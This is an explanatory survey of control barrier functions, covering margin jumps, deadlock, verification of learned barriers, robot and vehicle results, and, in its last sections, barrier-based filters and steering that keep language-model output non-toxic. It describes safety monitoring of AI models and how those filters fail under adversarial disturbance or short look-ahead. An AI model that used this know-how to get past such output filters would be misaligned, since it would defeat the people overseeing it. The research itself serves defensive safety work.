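A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop and has 80 metres of clear road. A lorry then pulls out and stops 30 metres ahead. The margin h, which is the clear road minus the stopping distance, drops instantly from 40 metres to −10. The barrier condition does not prevent this drop because it only limits the rate at which h changes continuously.

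The remedy is to require h to stay at least zero after any possible jump. Where lorries may pull out 30 metres ahead, the car must never exceed about 17.3 metres per second, the speed from which it can stop in 30 metres, even though lorries seldom pull out. The step-by-step condition can catch jumps that the controller's own actions would cause, but only if the model predicts them.

### Keeping a second safe set

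Nobody can list every possible jump, so a designer also has to decide what should happen after one. An ordinary barrier condition moves a system outside the safe set back towards it, but treats a slight breach and a catastrophe as points on the same scale. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) uses two boundaries. Crossing the primary one puts the system in danger, and crossing the failsafe one is a catastrophe. The paper's example is the airliner that lost its engines in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The pilot could no longer keep a safe altitude but still avoided a crash.

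They rescale the barrier function so that it is 0 at the primary boundary and −1 at the failsafe boundary. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h/(h + 1)

where γ is a constant. Near h = 0 this is almost the ordinary condition with k = γ. As h approaches −1, the denominator approaches zero and the required recovery becomes much faster. With γ = 1 per second, h must rise at a rate of at least 1 when it is −0.5, 9 when it is −0.9 and 99 when it is −0.99. The ordinary condition would never require a rate above 1 in this zone. Moon and colleagues prove that a system that starts between the two boundaries never reaches the failsafe one and returns to the primary one. Inside the primary safe set, the formula is stricter than the ordinary condition, since it never lets h fall faster than γ, however large the margin.

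For systems in which the input controls acceleration, the two-layer controller uses a second-order condition that acts like a damped spring that stiffens without limit near the failsafe boundary. In a simulation, an object moves at 25 metres per second towards a wall at the 1-metre mark, and the primary boundary is at 3 metres. An ordinary high-order barrier with linear rates failed to prevent a collision when the object started at 2 or 5 metres. The 5-metre start was on the safe side of the primary boundary, but the object was moving too fast for the high-order guarantee to apply. The two-layer controller avoided the wall from both positions.

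It did so with accelerations no car could produce, because the simulation put no limit on the input. The peak was between 200 and 5,500 metres per second squared, depending on the starting point and the damping. Even at constant deceleration, stopping from 25 metres per second in the 4 metres between the 5-metre mark and the wall takes 78 metres per second squared. With real brakes, the second layer works only if the car can still avoid the failsafe boundary after breaching the primary one, so the designer needs to place the primary boundary far enough from the failsafe boundary. The proofs also don't cover a jump that lands beyond the failsafe boundary.

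### Deadlock

A safety filter can leave a robot stuck in front of a pillar without breaking any safety rule. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that an ordinary filter can create such resting points only on the edge of the safe set. While the filter is correcting the input, the barrier condition holds with equality, so dh/dt = −α(h). At a resting point dh/dt is zero, so α(h) is zero and therefore h is zero.

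They also show that the location of these resting points does not depend on α or on which h describes the same safe set. Tuning k therefore can't remove them, though changing the nominal controller or the filter's weights may. For a system with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, their results imply at least one such point. If the obstacle is a round pillar, the point may be harmless in practice, because the robot gets stuck only if it approaches exactly in line with the goal, and a small nudge sends it round the side. Other resting points attract the robot from a whole region. For one non-convex obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found that every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal produces a resting point of this kind.

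Filters can also make a system circle forever or drift away without limit. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which a linear system with a linear barrier function has unwanted resting points, drifts away or always reaches its goal. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions for unwanted resting points to exist when several unsafe regions overlap.

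Some remedies for deadlock change the optimisation program. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) studies programs that combine safety with a condition for progress towards the goal. Its modified program removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set, but only some on the edge. According to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), one remedy for ordinary filters relaxes the safety constraint, which can let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the edge. Mestres and colleagues show that an ordinary filter's deadlocks are always on the edge, so this remedy is a poor choice when the loss is permanent.

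It is safer to leave the filter unchanged and give the nominal controller a temporary goal to one side of the obstacle. This requires a planner that has a model of the obstacle's shape. Without one, stopping may be acceptable, unless waiting is also harmful, as it is for a robot whose battery is running down.

### The wrong quantity

Suppose half the varieties in the seed bank no longer germinate. The catalogue still lists 100, so h is still 60 and the manager may use up six this year. All six could come from the 50 varieties that are still alive. No test of the barrier condition will reveal the problem, because the filter is working as designed.

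The owners can find this fault only by directly measuring what they care about, here by planting a sample from each jar. That uses up seed, and in other systems an independent check takes money or time. If the check reveals a second quantity worth protecting, that quantity needs its own barrier, which may conflict with the first.

People can sometimes recognise a failure but can't write it down as a formula. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives tailgating as an example. One way around this is to learn the barrier from data, but that makes the guarantee harder to prove.

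### What training on examples establishes

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical training procedure. It samples states and labels each one safe or unsafe. It penalises the network when h is too low at a safe state or too high at an unsafe one, with extra weight on the worst unsafe samples. A second phase adds a penalty wherever the barrier condition fails at a safe sample. If every penalty reaches zero, h has the right sign at all the sampled states and satisfies the barrier condition at the safe ones.

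That doesn't show the labels are right. A car 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second has not crashed, so a simple labelling rule would mark it safe, but it needs 40 metres to stop. No valid barrier function can be positive in that state, so training can only find a compromise between the label and the barrier condition.

Random sampling can also miss faults in the states between the samples. If 10,000 fresh random states are tested, a faulty region that fills 0.03 per cent of the space will escape detection about one time in twenty. In a system with six variables, a block of that volume can span 26 per cent of the range of every variable. The controller also doesn't choose states at random, and a task that rewards it for going close to the edge of the safe set may lead it into the faulty region.

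### Verifying a learned barrier

A verifier checks whole regions instead of single states. The method of Vertovec and colleagues divides the space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Within each simplex, it calculates linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output, its slope and the equations of motion, then combines them into bounds on the barrier condition. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the lower bound is never negative, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the upper bound is negative at a state where h is positive, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are too loose, and the method splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the check.

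The new method verified six networks for systems with two to four state variables, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons and took 145 seconds. A network with only two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 2,147 seconds and required 3 million simplices, so the difficulty depends on the system as well as the size of the network. An older method, which uses a general-purpose logic solver, took 635 seconds on a case that the new one finished in 1.7 seconds.

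*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking barriers built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network's output is piecewise linear, so the edge of its safe set consists of flat pieces. The method lists these pieces and checks that the system never moves outwards through any of them. This condition is necessary and sufficient, so the method can also prove that a barrier is wrong. It falsified 7 of the 24 networks tested.

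The proofs by Ren and colleagues cover systems without a free input, so any controller must already be part of the equations. As in Nagumo's theorem, the proofs check the motion only at the edge of the safe set. If a network passes, the system stays in the safe set, but the result doesn't limit how fast the margin may shrink as the system approaches that edge.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables. Ren and colleagues needed 774 seconds for a network with two layers of 96 neurons on a two-variable system, but more than eight and a half hours for one with two layers of only 12 neurons on a six-variable system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same obstacle for functions used to prove that a system settles at its target. Its verifier runs on graphics processors and is much faster than earlier ones, but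 the paper still describes verification as likely to become intractable for systems with very many variables. A barrier that takes a camera image as its state has thousands of inputs, far more than any system in these experiments.

Verification also assumes that the equations of motion, or the error bounds on them, are correct. A proof based on dry-road braking does not guarantee safety on a wet road, whether h came from basic physics or a neural network.

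### Barriers learned from demonstrations

Yang and Sibai learn a barrier when nobody has specified the failure set. They start with a controller that performs the task but ignores safety, the equations of motion, and recordings of an expert doing the same task safely. States that the controller would visit but the expert avoids are probably dangerous. They train a network to distinguish these states from those the expert visits, then use its outputs as labels for training the barrier. The full method then runs the controller with the barrier as a filter, compares its paths with the expert's, and repeats the process.

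The table compares the results with those of a barrier trained on the true labels. A run succeeds if it reaches its goal.

| Task | State variables | Collisions, learned labels (%) | Collisions, true labels (%) | Success, learned labels (%) | Success, true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
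| Car at constant speed | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

Two earlier methods that learn from demonstrations had collision rates of 66 and 75 per cent for the drone. The figures for learned labels come from a faster version that trains the barrier only once, at the end. Training the barrier in every round cut the drone's collision rate to 9.3 per cent, still about six times the rate with true labels.

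The network also labels safe places as unsafe if the expert had no reason to go there. In the first task, the demonstrations passed close to the obstacle, so the network classified distant open space as unsafe. The results depend strongly on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set separately for each task. Their expert was itself a controller with a safety filter, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human demonstrations. A network also can't learn from demonstrations to avoid a danger that the expert didn't know about.

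### The evidence to ask for

An assessor should start with the proof that h is valid and the list of its assumptions. The list should give the region of states, the equations of motion, the input limits, the function α, the sampling time, and the bounds on disturbance, measurement error and delay. If one of these bounds is missing, the proof presumably sets that quantity to zero. For a learned barrier, the assessor should also ask which version of the network the verifier checked, because retraining invalidates the proof.

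Measured violation rates show whether the assumptions hold in practice, but measuring them takes many trials. If 100 trials produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Supporting a claim of less than one violation in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials with no violations. The trials should resemble the conditions of use, and an instrument separate from the filter's own sensors should record the violations. It also helps to report the smallest margin in each trial, because the violation rate does not distinguish near misses from comfortable passes. Testers can learn more from fewer trials by deliberately adding faults, such as weaker brakes or a longer delay, and finding the point at which the filter fails.

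The record should also include how often the filter intervenes and how large its corrections are. If it never intervened, the trials tested only the nominal controller. Running the same trials without the filter, as Kim did, shows how much difference the filter makes. A rise in interventions after a software update suggests that the nominal controller has changed and may need retesting.

Finally, the assessor should ask what the machine does when the program has no solution. The designers should be able to name the fallback command, report how often the machine has used it, and show tests that forced its use. A low count is not enough to show safety, because Kim's simulated robots often collided without any solver failure. A program with slack in its safety conditions may never record a failure, so the assessor also needs the slack values. Any value above zero marks a moment when the filter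 violated its barrier condition.

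## Results in vehicles, robots and learned controllers

The strongest evidence for control barrier functions comes from physical machines, because engineers can describe the motion of a car or robot arm in equations and compare the proof with what the machine does. But most of the results are from simulations, and many hardware tests report only a few runs.

### Cruise control

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the method in 2014 with adaptive cruise control as their example. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it unless a slower vehicle is in the way. They took the safe distance from a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is the distance the car travels in 1.8 seconds. The margin was therefore the gap minus 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. The controller could relax the set speed but not the safe distance,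 so the car slowed below the set speed whenever the two conflicted.

These first results were simulations. Aakar Mehra and colleagues ran the controller on scale-model cars in 2015, and in 2023 Anil Alan and colleagues reported tests on a full-size heavy truck. The truck's engine and brakes did not respond exactly as the model predicted, which weakened the guarantee. Alan and colleagues measured the discrepancy and added an allowance for it to the barrier condition.

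### Segways, robot arms and racing drones

Singletary (2022), in the Caltech doctoral thesis *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, explains that such hardware tests were still fairly rare because the method needs a very accurate model and a barrier function is hard to formulate properly.

A Segway near a wall has to speed up before it can stop, because it slows down by leaning back, and to lean back it must first drive its wheels forward. A backup barrier suits such a machine because the designer only needs a fallback controller that brings it to rest. Singletary demonstrated backup barriers on a Segway only in simulation, while Cosner and colleagues used a physical Segway fitted with a stereo camera.

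The racing drones were real too. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = λ·u_pilot + (1 − λ)·u_backup

The weight λ falls as the drone nears the edge of the safe set, so the backup controller gradually takes over. This requires neither the slope of h nor a quadratic program. In a 2022 journal article on the same work, Singletary and colleagues reported keeping a piloted drone inside a virtual fence at more than 100 kilometres per hour, using a 10-gram microcontroller for the calculations. This shows that the method can run on a fast drone, but such a demonstration does not provide a failure rate.

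For robot arms, the thesis uses a barrier function that includes kinetic energy:

h = c·(distance to the obstacle) − kinetic energy

This is another form of the car's stopping-distance function. For a car of mass m that brakes at a rate a, setting c = m·a and dividing h by c gives d − v²/(2a). In tests on a six-joint arm, the part of the task near the obstacle took 5.79 seconds without a filter. With the filter, it took 10.07, 8.06 and 6.86 seconds at c values of 250, 500 and 1,500. The arm avoided the obstacle at all three settings, and the filter added about one to four seconds.

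Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for such arms. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a filter for a seven-jointed arm that uses a full model of the arm's dynamics and handles 168 barrier conditions about 1,900 times a second.

### Fixed-wing aircraft and lane changes

The filters described so far mostly rely on the input entering the equations linearly, which an aeroplane's bank angle does not. Suppose an aircraft is already climbing at its steepest permitted angle of 10 degrees, and its wings produce lift equal to 1.1 times its weight. With the wings level, all the lift points up and the nose rises past the limit. If the aircraft banks 30 degrees to either side, the upward part of the lift is only 0.95 times the weight, and the nose drops. The set of acceptable inputs is therefore non-convex, as it was for the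 robot swerving round a pillar, because it includes banking left and banking right but not their average, wings level. A solver may not find the closest acceptable input in time.

In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) avoid this by not requiring the closest input. They simulated an unmanned aircraft weighing about 7 kilograms that learned to fly through a series of waypoints. Their h is the smallest of five margins. Four are the distances to the highest and lowest permitted speeds and to the steepest permitted climb and dive. The fifth is how far above a 400-metre floor the aircraft would be after pulling out of its current descent. They proved that the aircraft can always satisfy the barrier condition for all five margins by levelling its wings, raising its nose and setting its thrust to hold its speed.

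With one safe action known, they tried three overrides:

- Apply the known safe action whenever the proposed one fails the barrier condition.
- Search along the straight line between the proposed action and the safe one, and take the nearest point that passes.
- Train a neural network to suggest a closer safe action, then check it and fall back on the line search if it fails.

None of the overrides led to a violation, while each of the five learning methods used for comparison produced at least 10,000 unsafe flights during training. The crudest override performed almost as well as the neural network, apparently because the learning program learned not to propose actions that would trigger it. Training with it was also 1.7 times faster.

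In their other simulation, a car drove on a two-lane road with a vehicle ahead in each lane. It had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in its own lane, or from both vehicles when changing lanes. Here the neural network did earn more reward than the crude override. The override still matched the best of the comparison methods, again without violations.

In those comparisons, each moment in an unsafe state incurred a penalty of 1, but a crash ended the run and so incurred only 1 in total. Squires and colleagues report that the methods designed to keep penalties low seemed to learn to crash early. The method that ignored penalties had the fewest unsafe runs of the five, because a crash cut off its future reward. A strict constraint avoids this incentive to crash early.

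The test conditions favored the barrier functions, though. The designers derived them from the same equations the simulation used, and the vehicles ahead never swerved. Zero violations under these conditions confirms the derivation and the code but does not test the assumptions behind them.

### Learning with a filter

Reinforcement learning forms a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. This is dangerous on a real machine, so researchers began to filter the learner's actions. In 2019, Richard Cheng and colleagues combined a barrier filter with a learner that also estimated the unknown part of the dynamics from data. Their method recorded the filter's past corrections and added them to newly proposed actions, which steered exploration towards safe actions. They tested it in simulation on a pendulum and a line of cars.

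Later work has mostly examined when the filter should be active. Using it during training prevents accidents but also hides the consequences of bad proposals. If the policy proposes driving into a pillar and the filter steers around it, the policy still receives the reward for a successful trip, so the reward does not train it to avoid the pillar.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained some policies with a filter, some with a reward that penalised proposals for breaking the barrier condition, and some with both. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

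| Training | Reached the goal with the filter on (%) | Reached the goal without a filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4 |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Adding the barrier reward removed most of this dependence. The filter then contributed little to the policy's unaided performance, since 92.7 and 91.9 per cent are too close to tell apart with 1,000 layouts. The gap was wider, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent, when the researchers trained and tested the policies with random disturbances.

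Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found the same dependence with a filter that predicts future motion instead of using a barrier function. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly beyond its permitted area. The maximum score was 250. A policy trained with the filter and a mild penalty for needing correction scored 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. A policy trained with a penalty ten times larger scored 211 in both cases, but it still broke the safety limits with the filter off, so a good score without the filter does not show that a policy is safe.

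Performance can also drop when a filter is added to a policy trained without one. A policy trained with neither a filter nor penalties scored 222 on its own and 200 with a filter. It broke the limits in 83 per cent of its training steps, compared with 0.2 per cent for the policy trained with the filter. In five flights per policy on a real drone, always with the filter on, training with the filter raised the average score from 264 to 316 out of 375. Most of that gain did not require a filter during training, since a policy trained without one but penalised for violations scored 312.

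### Removing the filter or adding it late

Some researchers remove the filter because it needs a good estimate of the robot's state, which is hard to get on a walking robot. Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with a filter and a barrier reward, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that a policy trained without the barrier could not climb. They do not report the number of trials or falls.

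The proof does not cover a robot that trains with the filter but runs without it, whatever the robot has learned. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid for heavy manipulation in a similar way, states that its unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee. Removing the filter may be acceptable if a fall only scratches the casing, but the filter should stay on when nobody could repair the loss. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, so the policy learns strategies that seldom trigger it. That filter is itself learned, so any guarantee depends on its accuracy.

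An engineer can also add a filter to a finished policy. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) did this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent, averaged over ten trajectories. If that means ten runs in all, a robot that still crashed in a quarter of its runs would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing all ten without a collision.

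Barriers work less well when a neural network also supplies the description of the world. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes a planner that works in a latent space, a compressed representation learned by a network. The choice of α strongly affected the results in simulation. With α = 0, which forbids any loss of margin, the filter intervened in 91 per cent of steps and only 47 per cent of plans succeeded. With α = 1, 99 per cent of plans reached the goal, but more of them collided because the steps were too large for the filter's linear approximation. The best compromise was α = 0.2, with which 76 per cent of plans succeeded and 18 per cent still ended in a collision.

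### Language models that command machines

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plans the task and barrier functions filter the resulting motor commands. A language model can turn "clear the table" into a series of movements, but it is slow and sometimes wrong. The filter doesn't depend on why the model chose a movement.

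*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on a real robot that takes instructions in plain language. A shield checked the robot's actions, so the results are evidence for filtering in general, not specifically for barrier functions. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. The success rate was 61.1 per cent in both cases, so the shield seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures rather than completed tasks.

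*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems and recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable from one millisecond to the next. Control engineers already have tools for slow answers, which act like delays, and for failed requests, which act like lost messages. Du and Chan treat a wrong answer as a disturbance and assume a limit on how likely large errors are. They call the resulting argument a design template rather than a theorem, and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

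A valid filter keeps h above zero however bad the model's proposed movements are, provided the model can't change the limits. If it can, a wrong answer can move the safe set, and the filter will then enforce the wrong one. Even with fixed limits, a filter that only measures distance won't stop a robot from pouring bleach into soup if the robot keeps the required distances.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, let the model write the safe set but not the barrier function, because they consider barrier functions written by language models unreliable. In their simulations of a car keeping its lane on slippery roads, the margin is a probability:

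h = (chance of staying in the safe set over a fixed future period) − (required minimum)

They prove that the expected chance of staying safe does not fall below the minimum if the controller always satisfies a version of the barrier condition. The guarantee applies to the average, so if the minimum is 90 per cent, half the journeys could have only an 80 per cent chance, provided the other half were certain to stay safe. It also covers only the safe set specified in the model.

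### Language models that write barriers

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write barrier certificates, an older concept related to control barrier functions. It contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model must also write a controller.

| Model | Valid after a single prompt (%) | Valid with examples, checking and retries (%) |
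|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

In the full procedure, the program first looks up a solved problem that resembles the new one and shows it to the model. After a quick test of the model's answer at 5,000 sample points, a solver searches for counterexamples, as with learned barriers. If it finds any, the model tries again. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on ten systems, most of which combined trigonometric and exponential terms. The solvers also had difficulty with these combinations.

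Some of the problems were easy. In one published example, each step shrinks the state's distance from the origin to a hundredth, so any circle that separates the starting region from the unsafe one works as a barrier. Another allows inputs of any size, which removes the difficulty caused by the limited force of real brakes.

Both models are now far behind the best available. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test of 105 problems, which also includes proofs that a system settles at its target. Their program verified answers to 81 of them, 63 without any feedback to the model, and solved eight of the ten systems left over from the earlier test. Their standard is also stricter. Taheri and colleagues sometimes approximated terms that their solvers could not handle, whereas Cao and colleagues keep the exact conditions and pass the hard cases to Lean, a program that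 checks mathematical proofs step by step. In one case a solver ran out of time on a condition containing a cosine, and the language model proved it in Lean on its third attempt.

Because the checker is this strict, the model's mistakes waste attempts but do not produce false guarantees. However, the checker does not test whether the equations of motion and the unsafe region are correct. For continuous motion, both tests check the barrier only at the edge of the safe set, so they set no limit on the rate of loss, and neither do the proofs by Ren and colleagues.

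### Use in commercial products

The clearest link to a commercial product is Flippy 2, a robot arm that Miso Robotics makes for frying food in restaurants. Singletary used barrier functions to keep a real, full-size Flippy 2 from hitting its surroundings, in a space so tight that the arm was never more than 11 centimetres from the frame around it. The software sometimes has to ignore an object, such as the basket the arm is about to grip, and the barrier offers no protection from that object while it is ignored. The experiment does not establish that the arms working in restaurants use barrier functions this way.

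Companies also sell the method as software. MathWorks offers a ready-made block for enforcing barrier conditions in its Simulink design program, and 3Laws Robotics, which Singletary and Ames helped found, sells robot safety software based on barrier functions. There seems to be no public record of how customers use any barrier filter or how often one fails.

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a related system that does not use a barrier function, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, much like the known safe action of the simulated aircraft. It waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with the pilot, so it is an example of least-restrictive control. Its record supports the idea of an automatic override with a fixed escape, but provides little evidence about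 the value of limiting the rate of approach.

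## Filtering what a language model writes

Several research groups have applied the barrier condition to the words of a language model, to keep it from producing toxic or dangerous text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. In the terms of control theory, the state x is the text so far, the input is the next token, and the equation of motion is

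x(next) = x(now) followed by the token

This equation gives the exact text that each token would produce, whereas an equation for a car only approximates its motion. The filter therefore doesn't have to allow for anything like weak brakes, wind or delay. The difficult part is h, which scores how acceptable a text is. A sensor can't measure this as it can a car's distance to a wall, so h is always a learned barrier here, computed by a classifier (a second model trained on labelled examples).

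### Deleting tokens

The simplest place to intervene is the list of probabilities. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Miyaoka and Inoue tried to keep a model's text cheerful, as a stand-in for keeping it safe. They used a classifier that gives every text a positive, a neutral and a negative score, which add up to 1, and defined

h = (positive score) − (the larger of the other two scores)

The filter deletes every token that would break the step-by-step condition h(next) ≥ r·h(now). If the text so far has h = 0.5 and r is 0.8, the next value must be at least 0.4. The filter therefore blocks a token that would lead to 0.35, even though the text would still count as positive, but allows one that leads to 0.42. The limit then drops to 0.336, so the token after that may bring h down to 0.35. With r = 0, the filter becomes an ordinary blocklist, which deletes only the tokens that would make h negative.

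After the deletions, the filter scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the filter deletes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Miyaoka and Inoue prove in the extended version of the work, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), that this is the smallest change to the probabilities that satisfies the condition, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This corresponds to the smallest correction to a steering or braking command.

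The language model, Llama 3 8B, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and running the classifier on all of them would be slow. The algorithm therefore tests tokens from most to least probable until 30 have passed, then draws the next token from those 30.

In the 2024 experiment, the model continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times, adding up to 30 tokens each time. The blocklist deleted an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for r = 0.2 and 162 for r = 0.7, even though those two rules are stricter. Miyaoka and Inoue observed that the blocklist often let the text drift close to h = 0, where many of the next candidates presumably fail.

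The 2025 experiment used 50 openings from Reddit posts, chosen because the unfiltered model's continuations of them were not positive. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results for naturalness and positiveness from 0 to 1.

| Retained fraction r | Tokens deleted per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
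| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The filter clearly made the text more positive, but the blocklist accounts for nearly all of the gain up to r = 0.8. Neither rating shows a clear trend between 0 and 0.8, and three of the four rate limits in the table's middle rows either deleted more tokens than the blocklist or saved fewer than 40 tokens. The saving from the first experiment mostly disappeared. This evidence gives little reason to prefer a rate limit to a blocklist.

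If r = 0.8 and h starts at 0.5, the condition guarantees an h of at least 0.16 after five tokens, but only 0.0006 after thirty. For anything longer than a sentence, the rate limit therefore guarantees almost nothing beyond what the blocklist does.

At r = 1 the score must never fall, and the model began to write strings of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter". The condition is easier to meet than it is for a car, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens nearly always contains one that a sentiment classifier rates as positive, but meeting it here produced nonsense. Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove that such a token always exists, and their algorithm has no fallback if none does.

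### Unfinished sentences

The classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to fragments. The classifier may score "It is a nice day." correctly but have no sensible score for "It is a". Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", a friendly sentence that the filter would cut off at "clumsy".

Their remedy is to look further ahead. The language model writes several candidate continuations of three tokens each, and the filter tests h only at the end of each. It keeps drawing candidates until K are acceptable, then picks one according to their probabilities. They compared this with an existing method that draws K candidates and takes the one with the best score, even if it is unacceptable. With K = 2, that method produced non-positive texts 30 per cent of the time, while the filter never did. With K = 5, neither method produced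 any non-positive texts.

A three-token look-ahead is still too short for the clumsy friend's sentence, which only turns positive at "aspirations", at least six tokens after the insult. A longer look-ahead would help, but longer candidates are less likely to be acceptable by chance, and the model has to generate the rejected ones too.

### Steering the first token

A filter can also act inside the model, before the model computes probabilities. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vectors influence one another. After the last layer, the program predicts the next token from the last vector in the sequence.

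Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat depth in the network as time. The state is the whole set of vectors, and it moves continuously from the first layer to the last while the model produces one new token. They assume that a controller can steer the first token's vector freely at every depth and leaves all the others alone. Their barrier function is

h = (toxicity threshold) − (toxicity score of the last vector)

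The controller cannot move the last vector directly. It moves the first vector, which only changes the direction in which attention moves the last one. The barrier function therefore has relative degree two, like the car's distance to the wall, and needs the high-order form of the condition.

Their main result is that almost any smooth toxicity classifier gives a valid second-order control barrier function in this model. The proof requires the classifier to have a non-zero slope on the edge of the safe set and in the region considered outside it, because a zero slope can't be used to tell which direction leads to toxicity. It also requires that the first vector can push the last one in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that this second condition holds for almost all choices of the model's attention weights, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible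 weights.

The result is very general, but much of that generality comes from its assumptions. It assumes that the steering can be as strong as necessary, the classifier is twice differentiable, each pass starts inside the safe set, and the layers form a continuum, whereas a real model has a few dozen separate layers. Silvestre and colleagues show that suitable steering exists, but they put the design of the controller "outside the scope of this paper" and report no experiment.

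### Keeping a fixed clearance

When the margin is nearly gone, a small error in the toxicity score can put the text over the threshold. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep the model with the steered first token but demand a fixed clearance ε. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as h comes down to ε:

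V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε))

The designer also picks a target clearance, h_c, larger than ε. The condition is

dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(h_c))

where β sets the speed of recovery. Below the target, the penalty must shrink, so the margin has to grow. With ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, the margin must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when h is 0.2. An ordinary barrier condition with k = 1 would let it fall at a rate of 0.2 there. Above the target the margin may fall, for instance at up to 0.28 when h is 0.4. Singh and colleagues prove that h never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower, provided the margin isn't already falling too fast at the start.

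Singh and colleagues tested this on a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with a filter of the kind Silvestre and colleagues propose. Neither filter let a run cross the threshold, but 1.3 per cent of the runs came closer than ε, which the theorem rules out. They suspect the simulation's time steps are the cause, since the proof covers only continuous control. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1 to the steering, 18 per cent of runs crossed the threshold with the new filter and 55 per cent with the older one.

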